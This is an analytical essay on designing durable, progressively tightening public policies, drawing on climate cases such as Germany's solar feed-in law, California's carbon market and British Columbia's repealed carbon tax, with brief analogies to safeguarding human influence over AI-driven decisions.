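This can bring in policies that seem unrelated to the problem. American schools depend heavily on local property taxes, so families who can afford it move to suburbs with well-funded schools and drive further to work. A state that wanted to reduce car emissions might therefore guarantee minimum funding for every pupil, or lower property taxes for families with short commutes. The tax cut would mainly influence families still choosing where to live, so Levin and colleagues think it would achieve little without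 other measures.

### The three questions

Levin and colleagues suggest asking three questions about any proposal:

- What can make it difficult to reverse immediately?
- What can entrench support for it over time?
- What can expand the population that supports it?

They look for answers in the four processes they use to explain why QWERTY keyboards and American private health insurance have survived. They consider immediate lock-in useful, but entrenchment and expansion essential.

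Lock-in gives a policy time to build support. A new subsidy might survive a change of government because its opponents lack the votes to repeal it, but they may win those votes later. If nobody relies on the subsidy by then, its opponents will probably repeal it. A policy can do without lock-in if its beneficiaries organise before anyone tries to repeal it.

Support for a policy has to expand to other groups and countries because no central authority can make everyone act. If a thousand households defended a subsidy for solar panels forever but nobody else wanted one, the effect on the climate would be tiny.

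Entrenchment and expansion are essential to this strategy, though not necessarily to solving the problem. A government powerful enough to impose a comprehensive law and keep it in force would not need a growing number of supporters. Levin and colleagues think governments can rarely do this.

### Small steps and large laws

To explain their preference for small steps, Levin and colleagues use a table by Benjamin Cashore and Michael Howlett, which classifies policy changes by their size and by whether they last:

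| | Large change | Small change |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes accumulate** | "Classic paradigmatic": a major reform that nobody reverses | "Progressive incremental": a series of small steps in one direction |
| **Changes cancel out** | "Faux paradigmatic": a major reform that a later government reverses | "Classic incremental": small steps back and forth |

Levin and colleagues favour progressive incremental change. They argue that a law requiring everyone to change at once usually attracts too little support to pass. If it passes, the shock may lead people to resist it or fail to comply. Here they disagree with the legal scholar Richard Lazarus, who wanted a major climate law that later legislators would find hard to undo. They also think researchers often mistake the end of a long series of small changes for a sudden transformation.

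The table is easier to use in hindsight. When Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, nobody could be sure whether the reform would last or a later government would reverse it, as happened in 2011. Similarly, a carbon price that rises every year looks like progressive incremental change, but a later government could abolish it.

Small steps are practical because officials can often take them without reopening an argument about goals. Lowering a speed limit from 60 to 55 miles an hour is easier than persuading a country to care more about emissions. Barack Obama's health reform let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until they were 26. Levin and colleagues wrote in 2012 that this provision had immediately created a group of supporters, which made repeal less likely. When Republicans in Congress tried to replace the reform in 2017, their main bills kept the provision.

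One objection is that small steps may take too long. Levin and colleagues reply that a step is worth taking only if one can plausibly explain how it could lead to enough change in time. They also argue that gradual change may be faster than waiting for a large law that never passes or does not last.

Whether they are right depends on how quickly the steps build on one another. Suppose a policy covers 1 per cent of emissions and the deadline is 15 years away. If coverage doubles every two years, the policy will cover all emissions in just over 13 years. If it doubles every four years, it will reach only about 13 per cent by the deadline. Even in the faster case, at least half of all emissions remain outside the policy until two years before full coverage, so a delay near the end would do serious harm.

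If the deadline for structural AI risk were ten years away, a safeguard that protected 1 per cent of important decisions today would have to double its coverage about every 18 months to protect all of them in time.

### Finding and creating supporters

Levin and colleagues describe three ways to build support: bringing together groups with different motives, creating groups that benefit from the policy, and changing what people consider acceptable.

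Political scientists call an alliance of groups that want the same rule for different reasons a "Bootlegger–Baptist" coalition, after the preachers and illegal liquor sellers who both gained from bans on legal alcohol sales. For example, environmental groups might want a strict rule to spread because it reduces pollution, while companies already subject to it want their competitors to face the same costs. Each newly regulated company then has a reason to want the rule extended further. Environmental groups and companies also cooperated on voluntary emissions registers. The groups hoped the registers would lead to compulsory limits, and the companies wanted credit for early cuts if limits came.

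Levin and colleagues suggest that building a coalition may at first matter at least as much as making the rule strict. They recognise that this approach could entrench a very weak rule. A coalition may also fail to prevent a backlash when officials enforce the rule. For example, American paper companies and environmental groups both supported an amendment to the Lacey Act that let the government seize illegally logged wood. After the government took action against Gibson Guitar, two members of Congress proposed a bill to soften the law.

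Levin and colleagues also consider potential supporters when they compare policies. Economists often prefer a carbon tax to a market in emission permits because the tax is simpler and more efficient. But a tax concentrates costs on a few industries and spreads its benefits thinly, so it may create more determined opponents than defenders. A government can try to correct this by giving the revenue to potential supporters, as British Columbia did.

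A permit market creates some of its own defenders. Banks and traders earn money from it, and farmers may be able to sell credits for ploughing in ways that release less carbon. Traders have a particular reason to support expanding the market, since they would have more to trade. Levin and colleagues also mention American states that required electricity companies to offer renewable power. Customers who chose it became a new interest group that might later support compulsory targets.

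Changing norms could have a wider effect, because people may follow a norm even when it does not benefit them. Most societies now condemn slavery and colonialism, which many once accepted. But such changes can take decades or centuries, so Levin and colleagues advise against relying on them when time is short. It is quicker to present a new policy as an extension of something people already approve of.

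### A school for solar installers

Levin and colleagues suggest that a government could create supporters by training people to install solar panels. They only outline the idea, but the three questions help show what would have to happen for it to work.

Suppose a government opens a school that trains 200 installers a year. The decision is somewhat hard to reverse from the start, because the government has paid for the building, hired teachers and enrolled students who would object if the school closed. But a college could use the same rooms to teach plumbing, so the lock-in is fairly weak.

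Support should become more entrenched as graduates find work. They have spent time learning a skill that is worth more when people buy solar panels, so they have a reason to defend solar subsidies. Local companies can hire trained staff more easily, which lowers their costs. After five years there are 1,000 graduates, perhaps with a trade association to represent them.

Support could then expand to people who never attended the school. Cheaper installation attracts more customers, and households with panels want to keep the rules that let them sell spare electricity. Other towns may notice the jobs and open schools too.

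This depends on demand continuing to grow. If the region needs only 1,000 installers, the next 200 graduates will compete with existing installers for the same work. The existing installers might then ask for a licence that takes years to obtain, even though they still support solar power. The licence would protect their wages, but it would make solar panels more expensive and obstruct the expansion of solar power.

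Levin and colleagues warn policymakers about beneficiaries of this kind, such as older Americans who might oppose extending their public health insurance to everyone for fear of losing benefits. BP was an early supporter of emissions trading and set up an internal scheme, hoping that future rules would reward its early cuts. But BP and Shell's support for climate policy did not extend to measures that threatened their main business. In 2011 they lobbied the British government to oppose European fuel rules that would have penalised oil from Canada's oil sands.

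A government can also lose old supporters as it wins new ones, which Levin and colleagues compare to the arcade game "whack-a-mole". For instance, it might persuade the electricians' union to support solar power by reserving installation for qualified electricians, but this would put the school's graduates out of work, so support would shift from one group to the other without growing.

### Lasting goals and changeable rules

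In *Managing pandemics as super wicked problems* (Auld, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021), the four researchers apply their method to COVID-19 and argue that the pandemic had all four features of a super wicked problem. Governments had days or hours to act, and the World Health Organization could advise countries but not command them. People spread the disease through work and social contacts that they valued. Politicians had short-term economic reasons to delay restrictions or lift them early.

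The COVID-19 pandemic showed that making policies hard to reverse is risky when the evidence behind them may change. Scientists know that carbon dioxide warms the planet, so a government can be fairly confident that a lasting rule to reduce emissions will help, but at the start of a pandemic nobody knows exactly how the disease spreads. Thailand's early measures included foot-operated lifts because research suggested that people easily caught the virus from surfaces. Later research contradicted this, but the money had already been spent.

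Auld and colleagues therefore added a fourth question: what can ensure that lock-in, entrenchment and expansion lead to the intended result? They recommend making the goal durable but the rules that serve it easy to change. They call an institution that does this "thermostatic", after the thermostat, which keeps a house at a steady temperature by turning the heating on and off. A central bank similarly changes interest rates to meet a lasting inflation target.

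American protection of endangered species worked this way. The law required federal agencies to keep listed species viable. When scientists found that logging in old forests threatened one of these species, officials made large changes to forestry. The timber industry and its allies in Congress could not remove the requirement.

After an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, South Korea gave its disease control agency more expertise and independence. When COVID-19 arrived, the government quickly introduced testing and quarantine, and published detailed information about infections so that people would accept frequent changes to the rules. Britain had a scientific advisory group but had not clearly decided which health goals the group should serve or how to weigh them against economic ones.

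A country's response to COVID-19 could also depend on international rules that governments had locked in years before. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments agreed to rules that discouraged unnecessary limits on travel and trade. In January 2020, the World Health Organization's emergency committee took eight days to agree that COVID-19 was an international emergency. By then, the virus had reached 18 countries outside China.

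These comparisons are suggestive, but Auld and colleagues chose their examples after seeing how countries had responded. South Korea also differed from Britain in many ways besides the design of its institutions. Experts who assessed countries' preparedness beforehand did not judge it well. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second.

The advice to separate goals from rules still seems useful for AI, which changes quickly. For example, a law might require a tax office to be able to operate without its software, but let officials adjust how many assessors the office trains and how often those assessors practise.

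### Which goal comes first?

A durable goal may still lose out if officials weigh it against every other goal whenever they make a decision. Cashore, one of the four researchers, has since argued that governments choose unsuitable policies because they misunderstand what kind of problem they face. Cashore and Bernstein (2022), in *Bringing the Environment Back In*, distinguish four ways of thinking about a problem:

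| Type | What policymakers try to do |
|---|---|
| Commons | Stop people from exhausting a resource that they use, such as fish |
| Optimisation | Find the policy with the greatest total economic benefit |
| Compromise | Find an agreement that the affected groups can accept |
| Prioritisation | Put one goal first, and pursue other goals only in ways that do not undermine it |

In the Newfoundland cod fishery, officials and interest groups compromised on a catch larger than scientists thought the fish could withstand, and the fishery collapsed. If they had treated the cod's survival as a priority, they would have set the catch limit first and then negotiated over how to share the catch.

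Cashore thinks climate change and mass extinction are prioritisation problems, but policymakers have spent decades treating them as one of the other three types. According to a summary by IPPA, an association of public policy researchers, he recommended in a 2019 lecture that analysts look for policy levers that are "easy to pull" but "hard to reverse". The classification helps analysts decide what the strategy is for, and the diagnostic questions are about how to carry it out.

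Cashore and Bernstein argue that putting the environment first should not worry people who think good policy can reconcile it with economic growth, because if they are right, doing so won't sacrifice any growth. But someone might reasonably think that the two goals can be reconciled in most cases and still want to weigh them against each other in the rest. Environmental priorities can also conflict, as when a dam provides low-carbon electricity but floods the habitat of a rare species.

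A government that gave human influence this kind of priority would first decide which choices people must keep, and then consider how much automation could save. Researchers have no agreed measure of influence, so voters or legislators would have to choose the minimum level of influence.

### Testing a plausible story

Levin and colleagues look for policies with a "plausible logic" for starting a path-dependent process. This is a weak standard, because you can tell a plausible story about most policies. California's early subsidies for wind power, for example, could have created manufacturers who lowered costs and campaigned for more support. Instead, as they acknowledge, the subsidies helped to produce cheap turbines that performed poorly, and reinforced the belief that alternative energy was unreliable.

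Such a story is also hard to prove wrong. An analyst can say that the method worked if the solar school's graduates campaign for subsidies, and that the school needed to be combined with other policies if they do not.

A newsletter essay, *The Crisis of Zombie Social Science*, recommends that researchers make more predictions, even though many will be wrong, because doing so would help weed out bad theories. Levin and colleagues are sceptical of prediction in politics, but they could give probabilities for individual steps without claiming to know the whole future. For example, before the solar school opened, they might give a 70 per cent chance that graduates would form an association within five years, and a 40 per cent chance that it would campaign against a subsidy cut within eight.

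A useful record would cover many policies, including ones that the analysts expected to fail. Suppose they study 100 policies, of which 70 survive for ten years. Someone who knew only this survival rate could give every policy a 70 per cent chance. One way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting survival as 1 and repeal as 0. Lower scores are better, and this forecast would score 0.21 on average.

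Giving each of 100 policies a 70 per cent chance of survival would produce an average Brier score of 0.21 if 70 survived. The stories analysts build from the three questions would have to score lower to improve on that forecast. If the questions helped analysts pick out 50 policies with a 90 per cent chance of survival and 50 with a 50 per cent chance, and those proportions survived, the average score would be 0.17.

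The correct forecast about young adults' health insurance is encouraging, but it is one case, and politicians' hesitation to remove a popular benefit is not surprising. Auld and colleagues recommend writing down a policy's design and expected effects so that later officials understand how to support it. Those documents would be a good start for testing such forecasts if they included dates and probabilities. They would also have to cover more than whether a policy survives, because it can last for decades without becoming stricter or reaching anyone new.

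## Climate policies designed to tighten in steps

A carbon tax that stays at one dollar a tonne for 30 years is durable but nearly useless. Levin and colleagues want policies that last and also become stricter, and climate researchers have studied two tools for this. Policy sequencing orders policies so that each removes a barrier to a stricter one. A ratchet is a rule or procedure that makes a policy easier to tighten than to loosen.

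### What holds a policy back

Most economists recommend a carbon price that rises over time, but in 2016 such prices covered only about 13 per cent of global emissions, and most were low. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, argued that governments often cannot start with a high price but can start with policies that make one possible later. Their framework, published in a journal the next year as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), identifies four barriers:

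| Barrier | Why it limits policy | Earlier policies that can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Deep cuts need expensive technology, and rigid rules waste money | Subsidies that make new technology cheaper, followed by more flexible rules |
| Opposed interests | The companies that would lose are well organised, while the people who would gain are scattered | Support for industries that will defend later policies, and exemptions or payments for opponents |
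| Weak institutions | Officials lack staff, data or powers, or another body can veto the best policy | Giving the task to an experienced agency, and starting with measures that need fewer approvals |
| Free-riding | Other countries benefit without paying, and factories may move there | Treaties, linked carbon markets, payments to reluctant countries, and cheaper technology that others want anyway |

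The tightest barrier determines how strict a policy can be. Suppose voters would accept a carbon price of up to $20 a tonne, industry could block anything above $35, and officials could administer anything up to $50. The price then cannot go above $20. If subsidies make clean power so cheap that voters would accept $60, the price can rise to $35. Further subsidies would not raise it again until the government had overcome industry's opposition.

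Lowering one barrier can raise another. Exempting steelmakers from a charge reduces their opposition, but other customers must pay more. Governments sometimes have to choose a policy that avoids the barrier altogether. The European Union chose emissions trading, in which a government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies buy and sell them. A decisive reason was that a European carbon tax would have needed the agreement of every member state.

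Analysts can easily mistake any series of policies for a sequence. Pahle and colleagues say that to identify a sequence, an analyst must show that a barrier existed, that an earlier policy helped to overcome it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard to establish.

### Germany pays for solar power

In 2000, solar power in Germany needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour, which made it far too expensive to replace coal. A law passed that year guaranteed the owners of solar panels and wind turbines a grid connection and a fixed price for many years. It was meant to create a protected market in which manufacturers could learn to make the equipment more cheaply.

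Costs fell until renewable power was close to competing with fossil fuels. Germany's early orders probably contributed a good deal, although by 2017 the world market was driving most of the reductions. The law also created supporters by directing money to new manufacturers and investors outside the large electricity companies, which had been reluctant to change. In 2002, responsibility for renewable energy moved from the economics ministry, which had mainly promoted established industries, to the environment ministry, whose staff wanted the policy to succeed.

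Germany then raised its 2020 target for renewables from 20 to 30 per cent of its electricity, and later added a target of at least 80 per cent by 2050. It has since moved the 80 per cent target forward to 2030. Renewables have supplied more than half of its electricity since 2023.

The policy's success put it at risk. The government had not limited how many solar panels could qualify, and customers paid for them through a surcharge on their bills. The surcharge rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013, which raised the yearly charge for a household using 3.5 megawatt-hours from about €126 to €184. The government responded by making support depend more on market prices, and later by holding auctions that awarded support to the developers willing to accept the lowest subsidy.

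Exemptions kept heavy industry from turning against the law. By 2016, more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of Germany's electricity, were paying a reduced surcharge or none. If none of them had paid anything, everyone else's surcharge would have had to be about a third higher than without exemptions to raise the same amount.

The supporters also became a possible obstacle. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that the renewable energy industry resisted replacing its subsidies with a stricter carbon price, because that would threaten its business. They call this kind of outcome a "bad lock-in". Germany got cheaper renewables, a strong coalition and successful wind companies, but it lost much of the solar manufacturing industry that it had paid to create.

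### California adds one sector after another

California's Air Resources Board, founded in the 1960s, spent decades regulating smog and built up a large technical staff. Dallas Burtraw, who co-wrote the framework, says this expertise and the trust that came with it were instrumental when the board later had to run a carbon market (*Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, a summary from the Potsdam climate research institute, PIK).

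State policies on energy conservation and renewable power in the 1970s and 1980s gave electricity companies experience with this kind of regulation and supported an early renewables industry. In 2002 the state passed a law on emissions from new cars and required electricity companies to obtain a set share of their power from renewable sources. It first set this share at 20 per cent, then raised it to 33, 50 and finally 60 per cent, with a 2030 deadline for the 60 per cent target.

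A 2006 law set a limit on statewide emissions. The board used it to introduce a standard for cleaner fuels and an emissions trading system. The trading system was a backstop in case the other policies did not cut emissions enough. Pahle and colleagues think this is better described as "ratcheting out", or extending policy to new sectors, than as making an existing policy stricter.

The coalition faced a test in 2010, when opponents proposed a ballot measure that would in effect have suspended the 2006 law. Renewable energy companies and other green businesses helped defeat it. Environmental justice groups on the left also opposed the carbon market, fearing that factories in poor neighbourhoods would buy permits and keep polluting. The state later required 25 per cent of the money from permit sales to go to disadvantaged communities. This departs from the textbook design of a carbon market,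 but it may have helped the market survive.

California's legislature has since extended the market twice. In 2017 it extended the market to the end of 2030, and in September 2025 it extended it to 2045 and renamed the programme "cap-and-invest". State emissions fell below the 2020 target four years early. The market probably caused only part of that drop. Permits in those years often sold for close to the state's minimum price, which suggests that other policies caused much of it.

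Other policies can make a carbon market redundant. Suppose companies would emit 110 tonnes and the limit is 100, so they must cut 10. If a renewable power rule cuts 12, no company is short of permits, and without a minimum price the permits would become almost worthless. Under California's minimum price, a company still saves money by cutting further. The minimum price also lets the subsidies and the carbon price work together, which is why Pahle and colleagues consider a minimum price essential to such a sequence.

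### Do other countries follow the same order?

Pahle and colleagues chose Germany and California because both are leaders in climate policy. *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) looked for the same pattern across the G20 and 18 other large emitters.

The researchers sorted national policies into eight types, such as regulations, subsidies, research funding and carbon pricing, and into six sectors, which gave 48 combinations. A country received a point for each combination it had used at least once, so subsidies for transport counted as one point and regulations for buildings as another. They then compared when countries first used each type.

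Fifteen countries in the sample had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020. Twelve of them tended to introduce it in a sector only after using all seven other types of policy there. In data pooled across the countries, carbon pricing also came last in every sector. The average gap between the other policies and carbon pricing ranged from 5 years in the European Union's members to 18 years in Canada.

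Countries that adopted a carbon price already had more climate policies than countries that had not. The study randomly paired each adopter with a country that had not adopted a price by that year, and repeated this 1,000 times. Adopters had used about 11 more of the 48 combinations. Adopters with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, but this result was weaker and depended more on which countries were in the sample.

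We would expect these findings if earlier policies lowered the barriers to carbon pricing, but also if carbon pricing were the hardest policy to pass and the earlier ones made no difference. A government that already planned a carbon price might introduce subsidies first to prepare for it, so the plan would explain the subsidies. Rich countries with capable officials may also adopt more policies of every kind. When the researchers allowed for differences between countries, the link between the number of policies and carbon pricing became weaker, and they do not claim that it is necessarily causal.

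The sample also leaves out several pioneers of carbon pricing, including Finland, Sweden and Norway, because the data on their other policies were incomplete. If those countries adopted carbon taxes early in their sequences, including them would make the pattern look much less universal. Five of the 15 adopters joined the European Union's carbon market through the same decision in 2003, so the study covers only 11 separate decisions. The score also gives one weak building regulation the same weight as a hundred strict ones.

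More recent adopters seem to have needed fewer policies beforehand, perhaps because cheaper technology and the example of other countries lowered the barriers. If so, one country's sequence of policies can shorten another's.

### Two European policies compared

Tracing how a policy developed can provide better evidence of cause than counting policies. In *Starting low, reaching high?*, Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020) traced the development of the European Union's emissions trading system and renewable energy directive, using official documents, earlier research and interviews with 19 experts. They counted a policy as stricter if its targets rose, it covered more emissions or countries, or its design made it more likely to meet its targets.

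Emissions trading became stricter in all three respects. When it began in 2005, each government set its own limit, gave nearly all the permits away, and had good reason to be generous to its own industries. Prices were low, which looked like failure but also contradicted warnings that the system would ruin European industry, and so made it easier to argue for tighter limits.

Free permits changed what companies lobbied for. One interviewee recalled that "all they would ask for in meetings was higher shares of free allocation", so companies spent less effort opposing the system itself. Governments also grew tired of bargaining with their own industries over permits. In 2008 they accepted a single European limit, although member states rarely like to give up this kind of power. Power companies began to pay for most of their permits in 2013, which shows that a government can withdraw a concession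 after it has reduced opposition.

The renewables directive had a more mixed history. In 2001 it set non-binding targets. The 2009 version made national targets binding and aimed to get 20 per cent of the Union's energy from renewables by 2020. The 2018 version raised the overall target to 32 per cent by 2030 but no longer bound individual countries. Experts disagreed about whether closer monitoring would make up for this.

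Much of the difference was financial. Several countries did not lower their subsidies as solar panels became cheaper, so investors made very large profits at the expense of customers or taxpayers. Spain was the first to react, around 2007 and 2008, and the Czech Republic, Italy and Bulgaria had similar crises. Governments cut support sharply, sometimes even for panels already installed. Many renewable energy companies failed, and the policy lost some of its defenders. Although cheaper panels had lowered one part of the cost barrier, the rising cost of the policy raised another.

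The interviews make this account more convincing than a list of dates would, but many of the interviewees were German, and some already knew the researchers. Leipprand and colleagues also chose policies that they thought likely to show sequencing. Outside events also mattered, including the financial crisis and Tony Blair's brief support for binding renewable targets. The study supports the idea that a policy can help create the conditions for its own tightening, but it cannot show how often this happens.

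### A schedule written into law

The simplest ratchet is a law that specifies future increases. Its supporters need to win only once, while opponents have to pass a new law to stop each increase. From 2013, the limit on emissions in Europe's carbon market fell each year by 1.74 per cent of a fixed starting amount. At that rate, the limit would take about 57 years to fall from the starting amount to zero. A 2018 reform raised the annual cut to 2.2 per cent from 2021, which would shorten that to 45 years, and a 2023 reform raised it to 4.4 per cent from 2028, which would shorten it to about 23.

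A policy can keep tightening on schedule but stop having much effect. The recession after 2008 reduced European emissions, and companies could also use cheap credits from projects abroad, so by the early 2010s they had about 2 billion spare permits. The limit on emissions was still falling every year, but hardly anyone had to cut emissions because of it.

The Union responded with a reserve that automatically adjusts the supply of permits. If more than 833 million permits are in circulation, the reserve takes in some of those due for auction. If fewer than 400 million are in circulation, it releases some. The original rule removed 12 per cent of the total each year, and the 2018 reform doubled this to 24 per cent until 2023. If 2 billion permits were in circulation and nothing else changed, getting below 833 million would take seven annual withdrawals at the lower rate and four at the higher.

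Legislators can also weaken a schedule without lowering the headline figure. *A post-2030 climate policy framework fit for reaching the EU climate targets* (Umweltbundesamt, 2026), a paper from Germany's environment agency, notes that the EU has added a 2040 target to its climate law along with several "flexibilities" in how to meet it. The target is a 90 per cent cut from 1990 levels, but countries will be able to meet a small part of it by paying for cuts outside the EU.

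### The Paris Agreement's reviews

The 2015 Paris Agreement uses a review procedure instead of a fixed schedule. Every five years, each country submits a new pledge, which should go further than its last one. Before each round, governments assess their collective progress. This way, governments did not have to predict in 2015 what they could afford in 2035. If solar power becomes much cheaper, for example, countries can promise more.

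Countries write their own pledges, however, and face no penalty for making a weak one or missing it. The pressure comes from publicity, other governments and domestic campaigners who can use the pledge against their leaders. A government that does not care about any of these can ignore the procedure or leave, as the United States has done twice.

The latest round of pledges was due in February 2025, and most countries missed the deadline. Only about 60 of the agreement's 195 parties had submitted or announced theirs by the end of September, though many more did so around the climate conference that November. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated that month that warming this century would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges in full, down from 2.6 to 2.8°C a year earlier. Changes in method accounted for about 0.1°C of the improvement, and the American withdrawal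 would cancel roughly another 0.1°C. The Programme estimated that warming would reach 2.8°C under the policies in force.

When countries adopted the agreement, projected warming was between 3 and 3.5°C, so the outlook has improved. Cheap solar and wind power would have brought some of that improvement without any treaty. The procedure has produced somewhat stronger pledges each time, but it has not made countries move fast enough to meet the agreement's goals, and it does little to make them keep their pledges.

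### A law that is easier to strengthen than to weaken

Richard Lazarus proposed a third kind of ratchet in *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change* (2009), taking the term "super wicked" from early work by Levin and colleagues. He argued that because a climate law imposes costs immediately, the companies and voters who bear them will try to weaken it for decades, long after the public has stopped paying attention. He therefore wanted Congress to commit itself in advance with a law that was hard, but not impossible, to change for short-term reasons and easier to change in ways that served its long-term purpose.

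A climate law designed to tighten in steps might let an agency tighten an emissions limit through its ordinary procedure, but require it to consult scientists and wait a year before loosening one. American rules on car pollution already had a similar asymmetry. The federal standard was a minimum, but California could apply for permission to set a stricter one, which other states could then adopt. California and other states did this repeatedly, and the federal government often tightened its standard to match.

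Special procedures can restrain an agency, but a later Congress can abolish them along with the limit. California also needed federal approval, and Congress revoked several of these approvals in 2025. Precommitment therefore protects a policy much better against gradual weakening by officials and lobbyists than against a new government that campaigned on repeal.

### One large law or many small ones?

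Levin and colleagues doubt that a large one-shot law would pass or that people would comply with it. They also object that the designers of such laws rarely consider how the laws could become stricter later.

That objection hardly applies to Lazarus, since making the law easy to strengthen was half of his proposal. His defenders could also argue that a law can cover the whole economy without demanding much in its first year. Europe created its carbon market in a single decision that covered thousands of power stations and factories, but the market began with free permits and generous limits. A government with a rare majority for climate action might also regret using it on a small measure, such as a training scheme for solar installers, instead of a broad law.

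The failure of an American climate bill supports Levin and colleagues' doubts about whether such laws can pass. In 2009 the House of Representatives approved a national carbon market by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have given away most of the permits at first and lowered emissions gradually, to 83 per cent below 2005 levels by 2050. Despite this gentle start, the bill never came to a vote in the Senate.

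California combined the two approaches. Its agencies often introduced a measure by regulation, which needed no vote in the legislature. Once the measure was working and had supporters, the legislature wrote it into law, which made it harder for a later governor's officials to undo. The state's renewable power requirement and its ban on new long-term contracts for coal power both developed this way. A policy is easier to protect by law at that stage than at the beginning, when it has few supporters.

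### The conditions for a sequence

A policy that tightens in steps needs a direction that people can be confident about from the start. Emissions have to fall, so a tighter limit on them is very unlikely to prove a mistake. The European Union's 2009 target for renewable energy in transport worked out less well. Countries expected to meet much of it with crop-based fuel, but evidence grew that clearing land for those crops could release large amounts of carbon. When the Union limited how much crop-based fuel could count toward the target in 2015, farmers and fuel producers had already invested in meeting it and had reason to resist the change.

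This approach also needs time between steps. Officials needed emissions data from the first few years of trading to design Europe's 2009 reforms well, and solar manufacturers needed more than a decade of orders to bring their costs down. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every few months, the 5 to 18 years that Linsenmeier and colleagues report would be a long time to prepare a strict rule for AI. A government can shorten the wait by copying a country that has already taken the early steps, but it still has to win its own supporters.

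The first step must therefore create domestic groups that will defend the policy, and these groups should gain from the next step too. Solar companies gain from a higher target for renewable power but may lose from a carbon price that replaces their subsidy. Governments can reduce this conflict by announcing at the start when a subsidy will shrink, so that companies don't plan on it lasting. Spain's solar companies had no such warning, and they could not save their subsidies once the government found them too expensive.

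## What became of climate policies built to survive elections

British Columbia's carbon tax should have been easier to defend than Spain's solar subsidies, because it raised money that the government could share with potential supporters. The province introduced the tax in July 2008 at C$10 a tonne and increased it by C$5 a year to C$30 in 2012. Levin and colleagues presented it that year as a policy whose design could create its own defenders, but the province repealed it in a single day in 2025.

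### The defenders British Columbia hoped to create

The government promised to return all the revenue by cutting other taxes, a design known as revenue neutrality. The main corporate tax rate fell from 12 to 10 per cent and the small business rate from 4.5 to 2.5 per cent. People on lower incomes received small income tax cuts and a credit. Levin and colleagues expected these benefits to entrench the tax quickly among businesses, which already had close ties to the governing centre-right Liberals. The government also shared revenue with municipalities and school boards that had promised to become carbon neutral. These bodies had a reason to defend the tax because they would lose considerable income if a later government repealed it.

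*Climate policy in British Columbia* (2023), a review that draws on interviews with six people involved in the province's policy, identifies another obstacle to repeal. A government that abolished the carbon tax would have to raise other taxes or accept a larger deficit, and either would be politically awkward.

Levin and colleagues thought the government could have done more to show people that the carbon tax was paying for their income tax cuts. But in the month before the tax began, the government had already sent every resident a $100 cheque bearing the name of the premier, Gordon Campbell. Many voters still doubted that it would give all the money back. Support for the tax fell by seven percentage points in the months after its announcement, while the price of petrol in Vancouver rose by about 41 cents a litre. The tax accounted for only 2.4 cents of that, but drivers may have blamed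 it for much more.

The opposition New Democratic Party campaigned to "axe the tax" in the 2009 election and lost. The financial crisis had begun by then, and voters trusted the Liberals more to manage the economy. *Climate policy in British Columbia* concludes that the tax survived partly through luck. The tax had already survived that election when Levin and colleagues wrote, but its design may have had little to do with that.

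### Seventeen years, then one day

Campbell's successor stopped the increases at $30 a tonne. The NDP eventually dropped its opposition to the tax and began raising it again after taking power in 2017. It kept the earlier tax cuts but used the revenue from the part of the rate above $30 for general spending and support for industry. When the rate reached $50 in 2022, the original promise to return the revenue through tax cuts covered only three-fifths of it.

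By then a federal law also protected the tax. Passed in 2018, it required every province to have a minimum carbon price, which began at $20 a tonne in 2019 and reached $80 in April 2024. If British Columbia had repealed its consumer tax, the federal charge would have replaced it.

However, the federal law also drew the province's tax into a national dispute. As prices rose in 2022 and 2023, Conservative politicians blamed carbon pricing for the cost of living, and the federal party adopted the slogan the NDP had used in 2009. The argument largely continued even though, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, the vast majority of households under the federal scheme received more in rebates than they paid. In September 2024, shortly before a provincial election, the NDP premier David Eby promised to abolish the consumer tax if the federal government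 stopped requiring it. Mark Carney set the federal rate to zero in March 2025, soon after becoming prime minister.

MacLeod (2025), in *BC Kills ‘Toxic’ Consumer Carbon Tax in One Day*, reports that British Columbia's bill to repeal the tax became law at 1:49 a.m. on 1 April, less than 24 hours after the government introduced it. Premier Eby said that the tax had become divisive and that British Columbians did not want it. He also argued that the province could not compete or keep life affordable if it were the only one with a significant carbon tax. The Greens opposed the bill at earlier stages, but nobody voted against it at the final reading.

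The deficit did not stop the government either. It had budgeted for $3 billion from carbon taxes that year, including a tax on industry that it kept. Eby said he would restructure the province's climate programme to help fill the gap.

He did not reverse the tax cuts that the carbon tax had paid for, so businesses could keep their compensation without defending the tax. This exposes a weakness in the original reasoning, because a benefit gives people a reason to defend a policy only if they expect to lose the benefit when the policy ends. The payments to municipalities and schools seemed to meet that condition, but MacLeod mentions no campaign by either to save the tax. People on low incomes did lose a benefit when the government ended a credit worth $504 a year to individuals with incomes under $41,000.

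Several studies cited in *Climate policy in British Columbia* estimate that the carbon tax cut emissions by 5 to 15 per cent, although a more recent one found a negligible effect across the economy. Regulation probably achieved more and provoked less opposition. A clean electricity standard led the province to cancel two planned coal-fired power stations and a gas-fired one, which would have emitted an estimated 10.8 to 16.6 million tonnes a year. The province's 2018 climate plan expected only 1.8 million of its 18.9 million tonnes of cuts to come from the carbon tax. Drivers could see the tax whenever they bought petrol, but few people knew what the regulations cost them.

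### Australia's repeal and Canada's industrial price

Australia's carbon price lasted only two years. A Labor government introduced it in July 2012, and the conservative leader Tony Abbott swore a "blood oath" to repeal it. He won the 2013 election, and parliament abolished the price in July 2014. Labor had offered tax cuts and help with energy bills but did not clearly link them to the carbon price's revenue. Logg-Scarvell (2025), in *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada*, considers this a likely major cause of the scheme's collapse.

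Canada's federal government explained its rebates better, and its consumer charge lasted six years, but no grassroots movement formed to defend it. Better communication may have delayed the repeal, although the two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show that it did.

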